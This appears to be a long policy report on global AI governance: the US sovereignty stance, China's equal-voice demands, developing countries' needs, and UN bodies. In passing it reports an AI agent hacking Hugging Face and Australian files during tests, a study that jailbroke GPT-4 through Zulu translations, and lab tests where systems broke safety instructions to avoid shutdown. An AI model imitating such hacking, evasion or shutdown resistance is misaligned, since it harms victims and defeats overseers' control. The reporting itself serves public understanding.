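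A limit on training would not have prevented the July attack either, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. To catch something like that, inspectors would have to monitor how companies use models internally. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband told the Council that governments need to see what AI companies are doing and that the leading companies had committed to allow it. He urged both sides to follow through. A state could not rely on such access to verify a treaty if companies can withdraw it.

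Inspectors can test a model directly, but they need to know that it is the one the company uses. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file, can prove that two copies are identical. Inspectors would have to calculate it on the company's working computers as well as on the copy they tested, and anyone with that much access might steal the model. One answer is to run the tests on a sealed computer that releases only the results. The United States and China would then have to agree on who builds that computer, and each would insist on taking apart a computer built by the other before accepting it.

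Even with complete access, inspectors could not certify that a future model is safe. In a letter that Burnham cited in November, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A model might still escape its operators' control after inspectors had confirmed that the company ran every agreed test and applied every agreed safeguard.

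## The United States' objection: national sovereignty

The United States rejected international control of AI. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Michael Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He advised the other members to do the same for their own people.

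Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made this case before. At the Council in September 2025 he needed less than five minutes for it, as an admiring article, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, noted. He gave a much fuller version in New Delhi in February 2026, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Donald Trump then told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

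The United States makes four claims: laws should come from representatives who answer to their own people, international bodies do not understand AI well enough to govern it, central control would delay useful technology, and the United States must not give up its lead over China. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Trump does not object to the Security Council as such. In the same speech, he rejected global taxes and the idea of a global government but thanked the Council for endorsing his peace plan for Gaza, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

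### A new name for AI

Trump also announced that American government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, could not find an official transcript that day and noted that reporters' versions of Trump's words differed in places. A week later, Trump signed an executive order telling the government to use the new term where the law allows. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

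The change could cause trouble in negotiations. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, and some campaigners want a treaty against building it. If the word covers all AI, such a treaty would ban even ordinary tools such as spam filters. Borenstein reported that world leaders who spoke after Trump kept saying "artificial intelligence".

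### Laws and the people who answer for them

In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI governance should meet the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". An American who dislikes a law on AI can vote against the politicians who passed it, but cannot vote out the staff of a UN agency. Many UN members are not democracies, and their governments would help choose the agency's rules.

However, a treaty does not have to bypass voters. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve one, so elected representatives would have to approve any AI treaty. Kratsios could answer that senators would vote only once, while the officials who interpret the treaty might stay for decades. That is a good argument against giving an agency broad powers, but a weaker one against a narrow duty, such as reporting an accident within a fixed time, because it leaves officials little to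 interpret.

People also have no say in other countries' laws, even when those laws affect them. Australians could not vote for the American politicians who decide how OpenAI must supervise its agents, though one of those agents opened their government's files. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* similarly pointed out that Kratsios had not explained in his 2025 speech how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help.

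The United States would reply that Australia can use its own laws to fine OpenAI or restrict its business there, and OpenAI would probably rather comply than lose the customers. But a small, poor country has much less leverage over a company, and fines imposed by any country after a pandemic would not undo the harm.

Yoshua Bengio described a different threat to sovereignty when he briefed the Council in 2025, warning states not to cede theirs to companies or to the models that companies deploy, according to the United Nations' transcript. António Guterres made a similar point in New Delhi the day before Kratsios spoke, saying that AI's future could not be left "to the whims of a few billionaires", as Telegraph India reported. Kratsios can agree with both men and still say that Congress should regulate AI, but Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI, so for the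 time being companies were making most of the decisions that he wanted to reserve for elected representatives.

### Whether the UN knows enough

In his argument about competence, Trump mostly attacked the people warning about AI. He told the Assembly that those who now say AI will kill everyone are "the very same people" who said global warming would do so within 12 years.

Borenstein traced the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report about the danger of warming by more than 1.5 degrees Celsius. The report did not predict that everyone would be dead by 2030. Guterres has warned about both the climate and AI, but Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are not known for climate science, and the last two run companies that sell AI. A better argument implied by Trump's remark is that predictions of disaster often fail and the people who make them seldom face consequences for being wrong. That is a reason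 to discount forecasts, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the July attack on Hugging Face.

The Stimson Center made a more serious criticism in 2025 when it observed that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The UN has been slow on AI too. States took 25 months to agree on the terms of a panel and a forum after Guterres's first proposal, and developers replaced their best models several times in that period.

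Congress was no faster, though, and few of its members are experts on AI. Legislatures hire specialists to make up for this, and the UN can do the same. Its Scientific Panel produced a brief about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to Borenstein, the brief on the attack warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

A defender of the American position could accept all of this and still object that writing a good report is much easier than deciding whether a company may release a model. An agency making that decision needs access to unreleased models and engineers who can test them, and most of both are in the United States. This objection seems right for now, and it is a reason to leave release decisions to national governments. It does not affect whether those governments should compare their test results.

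### Delay and the example of nuclear power

Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said was a foundation for abundance that was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

The comparison is an argument against heavy regulation, but not particularly against international regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not license American reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an American agency, does, and critics of slow licensing usually blame it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl also hurt the industry by turning many people against nuclear power, and an AI disaster could have the same effect. So even someone who wants as much AI as possible, as soon as possible, has a reason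 to want rules that prevent the worst accidents.

Kratsios would reply that international meetings with no power to regulate can still do damage by frightening national governments into passing bad laws. He complained in New Delhi that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintains "a general atmosphere of fear". One forum's effect on anyone's mood is hard to measure, and the AI companies themselves have issued some of the most frightening warnings.

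His worry about established companies is easier to support. A required test costing a hypothetical $5 million would hardly affect OpenAI but might force a start-up to close. Governments can avoid much of this problem by requiring tests only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as Amodei has proposed, because start-ups seldom train models that large.

Rules that differ from place to place also cost money, as the Trump administration argues at home. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to protect American AI from the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). If complying with the rules of 50 states is a burden, complying with those of 193 countries must be a heavier one, and shared standards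 would reduce it. The administration can still consistently oppose such standards on democratic grounds, because Americans elect a Congress that can override the states, while no elected body stands above the members of the UN. But on grounds of cost alone, it should favour common rules abroad as well.

### The lead over China

Trump said in the General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," Stan reported. He claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and promised to keep it there, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

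If the lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could delay some models by a few months and still be in front. The case against any delay is stronger if the lead is short, as Amodei believes. Kratsios said in New Delhi that when competitor nations announce breakthroughs, American companies recognise the "tell-tale signs of American innovation" in them. If Chinese developers do learn a lot from American models, they can catch up during an American pause even if their own research is slow.

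Nonzero objects that a race can become more dangerous as one side nears victory. A country that expects to lose permanently has a strong incentive to cripple its rival's AI programme by any means, including force. An American official could reply that a Chinese victory would be worse than the danger of a confrontation, and that no agreement can remove the incentive unless each side can check that the other is complying. Inspectors cannot yet verify compliance reliably.

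This is a strong argument against an unverified promise to slow down, but a much weaker one against incident reports and common tests, which would not delay anyone's next model. The administration seems to accept part of this distinction, since it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents two days after Kratsios spoke.

### What Washington rejects and what it accepts

"Global governance" can mean several things, and the American position differs between them.

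| | What it would do | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Global regulator | Make binding rules, or stop a model against the wishes of the country where its developer is based | Rejects it |
| Common technical standards | Let countries test models in the same way, while each decides what to do with the results | Rejects standards that international bodies impose; supports ones that industry leads |
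| Exchange of information | Warn other countries about attacks, accidents and weaknesses | Open to it, mostly with chosen partners |

Kratsios told the Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk. Other states want something close to one. In the 2025 debate, Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI, and Sierra Leone's said the world needed a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies.

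In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration explained why it distrusts standards from international bodies. It objected to burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct, and attempts by Chinese companies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Chinese companies do take part in international standards committees, and a standard can favor whoever writes it. But the United States loses influence over a standard if it stays away while China attends. Kratsios prefers that industry lead, and in New Delhi he announced an initiative to develop open and secure standards for AI agents.

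Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, gave the clearest statement on sharing information in June 2026. He said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Nextgov reported that the administration had not yet decided how far to go. The United States also joined more than 80 countries in New Delhi in signing a declaration on AI that includes voluntary safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026).

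Taken literally, Kratsios's statement rules out much less than its tone suggests. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, had already complained in 2025 that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into regulation, which he said is left to sovereign states (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

Kratsios answers that talk about AI at the UN "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". International bodies do sometimes acquire powers their founders did not expect. On AI, though, states have so far moved the other way, giving Guterres much less than the monitoring body he wanted.

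A UN recommendation could become binding on American companies abroad if other countries copied it into their own laws, and the American veto in the Security Council could not stop that. But those governments would be making laws for their own people, as Kratsios told them to. In practice, American officials have been less accepting of foreign regulation. In April 2026 Helberg told an audience in Brussels that the European Union's rules were driving American companies away. Advising an ally against a law does not violate its sovereignty, but it shows that Washington objects to strict regulation of American companies as well as to international control.

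In New Delhi, Kratsios also set out the administration's own idea of what sovereignty requires. He told governments to buy the best AI available and run it on infrastructure inside their borders, with help from American loans and technical volunteers. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies. That may be true of a data centre or a downloaded open model, but a country that relies on a closed American model has less control, as Anthropic's suspension of two models under American export controls showed.

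### The verification system Trump promised in 2025

On 23 September 2025, a year before he denounced a globalist scheme, Trump offered to help enforce an international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. He told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), lists both AI and efforts against biological weapons among the speech's subjects.

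He did not say how the system would work. AI could plausibly look for suspicious patterns in shipping records, satellite images and orders for synthetic DNA. But somebody would still have to visit the laboratories, and the United States refused to accept such visits in 2001. Other governments would also have to trust software that Americans had built, and a hostile government could dismiss any accusation as a fault in the program.

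Little seems to have come of the promise. The administration does not appear to have published a design, a budget or a timetable. Kratsios listed for the Council what the United States had done about AI, and MeriTalk's report of that list does not include a verification system.

The proposal is consistent with the sovereignty argument, because the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974. But it suggests the administration can accept international verification for a danger it takes seriously. Amodei's request for a ban on AI-made biological weapons is close to what Trump said he wanted to enforce.

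### What the United States does instead

Kratsios's list consisted of testing new models with the companies, clearinghouses where organisations coordinate repairs to security flaws, and guidance on how existing laws apply to harmful uses of AI. He called the approach "permissionless innovation", meaning a company can release a product without first asking the government.

The testing is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening section says the country refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order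 after postponement last month* (2026). Less than two weeks before, Trump had called off the signing of a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's lead, as AP reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

Existing criminal law works best against misuse. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses AI to rob a bank. Loss of control is harder to prosecute, because the main American law against hacking applies to people who break into a computer intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the July attack on Hugging Face. The victim could still sue for negligence, but only after the damage, and a court would have to decide what a careful developer should have done without a law that specifies it.

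On 29 September, six days after the Council meeting, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* names the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

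1. It monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

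The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard noted that it names no common auditor and no testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. The accord also sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. A public promise may still have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices, but it would have to prove the deception in each case.

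The accord would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case. An auditor might have found the agent's visit sooner and told OpenAI's board, but none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government, the public or the victim, and foreign governments have no role in the accord. The accord's outside evaluators resemble those Finland, Norway and the other leaders had requested that month. The main disagreement is about who sees the results and who can act on them.

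Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after the signing, ABP Live reported. His remark in November that he does not mind guardrails is consistent with his speech to the General Assembly, where he objected to foreign control and to stifling growth but also said that the government would keep an eye on the technology. The accord's signatories also left room for legally binding guardrails, writing that as AI develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them would be up to Congress, which would meet Kratsios's condition that Americans' own representatives write the rules.

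## Who writes the rules: China, developing countries and equal voice

Michael Kratsios advised every country to make its own laws on AI. This advice is most useful to countries that have frontier developers. Zambia could pass a law on how companies must contain their AI agents, but no frontier developer is based there, and most of these developers could stop serving Zambian customers without much loss. To have a say over frontier AI, most UN members need a say over the rules that companies in other countries have to follow.

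Many governments therefore argue that AI governance is legitimate only if every country helps make the rules and shares in the benefits. At a UN meeting in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

The demand for a say in AI rules is separate from the demand for a share of AI's benefits. Zambia could vote on every rule and still have no data centre. It would also be safer if the United States and China agreed on strict containment rules, even if it had no say in them.

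The moral argument for giving every country a voice in the rules is that people who bear a risk should have some say over it, and an escaped agent can reach any country with computers. The practical argument is that a developer that dislikes strict rules could move to a country whose government had no part in writing them and feels no duty to enforce them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set unequal rules. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and promised the others peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. About 190 states belong to it, which shows that many governments will accept unequal rules if they get something in return. But India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined and now has nuclear weapons.

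Giving states an equal voice leaves people unequally represented. India, with more than 1.4 billion inhabitants, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, each have one vote in the General Assembly, and some of the governments that vote there have never won a free election. A majority of small states also cannot make American or Chinese companies obey a rule that those companies' governments reject.

Most countries, though, now have hardly any voice. In 2024 António Guterres's advisory body found that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Most of the 118 are developing countries (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part in all seven, partly because one of the seven was the G7's own.

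### China's position

On 23 September 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should give equal weight to development and security, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology that force other countries to choose sides. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

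China asked for more on safety than the United States did. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Fu also wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he called for emergency response mechanisms.

But a government that gives development and security "equal weight" still has no guidance on what to do when the two conflict. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, offered a rule for that case at the same meeting. He said AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, Xinhua reported. Unlike Fu's principle, Barrot's rule would require a slowdown whenever safety research fell behind, if followed strictly.

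News reports of Fu's speech do not mention a reply to Dario Amodei's call for pacing. The clearest Chinese rejection came from the Global Times, a state newspaper, which described pacing as an attempt to curb China's AI development. An article in a state newspaper is weaker evidence of policy than an ambassador's statement. Still, Fu emphasized every country's right to develop, so China would be unlikely to accept a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead.

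China has also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters. It would coordinate policy and help countries, particularly poorer ones, acquire AI skills and technology. In December 2026 Mills still described it as a proposal, and it is unclear whether any other country has committed to joining. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the 2026 edition of the Shanghai conference, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so China's top leaders are paying attention to AI governance.

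The proposal does not fit easily with China's view that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology. China could reply that the new body would support the UN's work, as regional development banks support that of the World Bank. The voting rules would show how seriously China takes equal decision-making. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded and hosts, votes depend largely on how much money each member contributes. China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority.

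### What China would gain

China's position serves Chinese interests at least as well as the American position serves American ones. China is behind at the frontier and short of advanced chips. In the worked example of the race, a follower that could catch up had reason to refuse a shared slowdown unless the leader gave it something in return. "Equal benefits" can be read as what China would want in exchange for agreeing, and access to chips would probably be a large part of that.

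At another Council debate, Fu warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, elbalad.news reported. He was apparently referring to American controls on chip exports. He also told the September meeting that each country has the right to choose its own AI products, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That would suit Chinese companies competing for customers whom Washington wants to buy American products. Kratsios's advice in New Delhi that governments buy the best AI and run it in their own countries similarly suited American companies.

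One vote per country also suits China. It often works with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, usually as "the Group of 77 and China". The principle of sovereign equality also makes it harder for outsiders to object to how a government uses AI on its own people, for example in surveillance.

Equal decision-making would reduce China's power in the Security Council, where it has a veto and almost all developing countries do not. In October 2026 Fu said that the Council over-represents developed countries and that Africa deserves priority in any reform. But he opposed negotiating a written text or setting deadlines before countries reach a clear consensus, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). A consensus among 193 governments could take decades, and China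 would keep its veto in the meantime. He also spoke favorably of new regional seats that countries would take in turn. Such seats could give African countries a larger voice without making a rival such as India or Japan a permanent member.

None of this makes the argument for equal voice wrong. Zambia still has an interest in having a say over AI, even though China shares it. Chinese developers have also given other countries something of value by letting anyone download many of their strongest models. China's training programme is more modest. ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a UN group on AI capacity-building that China leads with Zambia had held three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives. That is about one person for each UN member state over two years.

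### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries had put their demands to the General Assembly before the Russian draft of November 2026. When the Assembly set the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called the full inclusion of developing countries "key", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. He added that other countries should not mistake the group's flexibility in the negotiations for willingness to give up its priorities, which included robust help with capacity-building.

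These demands stem from a fear of dependence. A country that runs its tax office or hospitals on a foreign model has to accept the developer's prices and changes, and a foreign government can cut off its access. Almost none of these countries could build a rival model. The frontier training run in the earlier example needed about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts of power for 100 days. In Zambia, many households had electricity for only a few hours a day in 2024, after a drought depleted the water behind the Kariba dam.

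Many poorer countries also have no specific law on AI and few people who can test a model. Guterres raised the shortage of testers on 23 November 2026 at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. WAM (2026) reported that he wanted countries to be able to test AI safety in their local contexts, using comparable assessments and common terms.

Local testing can find dangers that developers miss. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach sent GPT-4 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into other languages, including Zulu. The model complied with about 1% of the English requests and about half of the Zulu ones. Developers have since replaced GPT-4, and newer models may do better. Still, rich countries have a selfish reason to include poorer ones. An attacker anywhere can use a translation program, so a gap in a model's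 Zulu safeguards also endangers people who speak only English.

### A fund and 27 centres

Guterres said in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI "must belong to everyone". He meant access and a say in the rules more than legal ownership, since nobody at the UN has proposed taking models from the companies that built them.

He has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building to put this into practice, with a target of $3 billion. A UN-supported network for this work had 27 centres of excellence in five regions by November, according to WAM.

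The fund could not make the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives frontier developers. If it reached its target and divided the money equally among them, each would get about $25 million. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 850 advanced chips, or 3% of the number in the training example, and leave nothing for electricity or staff.

But it could do a lot for testing. The American institute that tests frontier AI has a budget of about $10 million a year, so $25 million would fund a similar one for two and a half years. Neighbouring countries could share an institute and keep it running longer. Paying for testers would also help developers and their home governments, who would learn about failures in languages and places they seldom check. Wealthy donors may find this easier to support than a fund that buys chips for their competitors.

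The fund would depend on voluntary contributions. Guterres can ask for money, but he can't make governments or companies pay.

### Open models and the spread of power

Clément Delangue would address unequal access by letting people download powerful models. A university in Lusaka can run an open model on its own computers, adapt it to Bemba or Nyanja, and keep its data in the country. The developer cannot raise the price, and neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch the model off.

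Running a large model is expensive, but much cheaper than training one. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips, and in practice about 16. Sixteen chips cost roughly half a million dollars, which a ministry or a large university could afford but most villages and small businesses could not.

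Open models therefore spread the power to use AI more than the power to develop it. The university still depends on Moonshot AI for a better model next year, and the company or the Chinese government could decide not to release one.

Users can also change an open model's answers. DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model, avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer them and released the new version. This should reassure governments worried about importing another country's censorship.

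The same freedom lets users remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping them make weapons. If testers find that a closed model gives such help, its developer can block the relevant questions within hours, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Poorer countries could suffer most from a dangerous release, since they have fewer doctors to fight an epidemic and fewer engineers to repair a hacked power grid.

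Developers can reduce this risk by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with small open models by removing texts about biological threats. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question, and the method may work less well on much larger models that can work out what they have not read. It also does little to prevent hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same skills as repairing it.

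A reasonable rule would therefore require that a model be tested before its release and kept closed only if it had specific dangerous capabilities. Most of what developing countries want from AI, such as help with teaching or farming, does not need a model that can design a virus. Developing countries would still object if only American and British testers decided which models were too dangerous for others to download.

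### The vote of November 2026

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters and includes all 193 member states, voted on a Russian draft resolution in the dispute over who should write the rules. It approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release of 25 November. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, and the Russian news site 72news.ru dates the vote to 24 November.

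Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. The first American resolution on AI, in March 2024, had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

The draft has 13 paragraphs and, according to its title, supports the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It would take stock of their first year and affirm the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI. It also calls for technology transfer and stronger digital sovereignty (a country's control over its own data and systems), according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) says the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a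 few countries and corporations. Both accounts rely on Russian diplomats, who had reason to describe the draft favourably.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. It usually confirms what a committee has approved, since the same countries vote in both. Even if adopted, the resolution would not be binding.

The United States and the European Union gave different reasons for opposing the draft. The American delegate said that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. This probably referred at least partly to open models, because Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged complaints that the text paid too much attention to open-source technology. A government can encourage open models, as the US administration's AI Action Plan does, and still not want the UN to recommend them over closed ones.

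Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had properly discussed the subject. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

Chumakov also mentioned complaints that the draft would create parallel negotiations and that it quoted selectively from a summary by the Global Dialogue's co-chairs. He said that Russia had removed the most controversial passages, and he accused some opponents of not wanting to prioritize helping developing countries. Both sides may have a point. Procedural objections can be an excuse to avoid discussing technology sharing, but procedure also matters to small countries, which cannot staff several overlapping negotiations.

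### Who supports a role for the UN?

Mills calls the vote the deepest split on AI that the UN has recorded. Earlier votes do not fit the reading that 79 countries support UN governance and 57 oppose it.

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the members of the Scientific Panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. In November the European Union opposed a resolution to support the same panel. European governments probably still supported the panel but disliked the resolution's text, and perhaps also its sponsor, Russia, which had been at war with Ukraine since 2022.

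Norway is an even clearer example. Its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked governments in September to explore a UN institution for frontier AI, and in November Norway voted against the Russian draft. According to Xinhua, Russia told the Security Council in September that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. It also said that international dialogue must rest on consensus, though the draft it put forward two months later did not have consensus.

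Governments disagree about whether the UN should be the main place to discuss AI and whether there should be stronger international oversight of the companies that develop it, and a single vote cannot separate the two questions.

| | The UN's role in discussing AI | International oversight of developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wants it to stay limited | Rejects it |
| Russia | Wants the UN at the centre | Wants each state to decide on controls |
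| China | Wants the UN at the centre | Supports stronger regulation, but did not endorse the September call for independent evaluators |
| France | Wants countries to make common rules at the UN | Wants a global mechanism with stronger oversight |
| Norway | Open to a new UN institution | Wants tests before release and independent evaluators |

On oversight, Russia is closer to the United States than to Norway, although Norway and the United States voted together. A developing country might agree with Russia about the UN's role and with Norway about testing, and could have voted either way.

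Developing countries were also divided. Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru. But the draft received only 79 votes in favour, so more than 40% of the Group of 77 must have opposed it, abstained or stayed away. Mexico, which is not a member of the group, voted for the draft but asked other countries to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

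Zambia abstained, objecting that nobody had secured the resources for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. It was hardly hostile to the text's aims, since it had chaired a meeting with China on AI capacity-building at UN headquarters in May, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

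## What United Nations bodies can and cannot do about frontier AI

The Global Dialogue has met once, for two days. Zambia feared that poorer countries would lack the resources to take part properly. Neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel can order a company or government to act. Only the Security Council could oblige states to control frontier AI, and the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

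Governments are at least paying attention to AI. Delegations mentioned it in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* reported that the Panel's job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. That mandate gives the Panel no power to enter a laboratory or make a developer answer questions.

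The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. They elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the independent international scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). António Guterres then proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed all of them on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations record. The other 72 members did not vote.

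The United States asked for the recorded vote and strongly objected to the Panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Six months earlier, it had let the founding resolution pass without a vote. Even so, the Panel has two American members. China and Germany also have two each, and no country has more.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its first findings on 1 July, in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel found that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and in laboratory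 tests some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. It said AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. This assessment was more cautious than the one Dario Amodei gave the Security Council in September.

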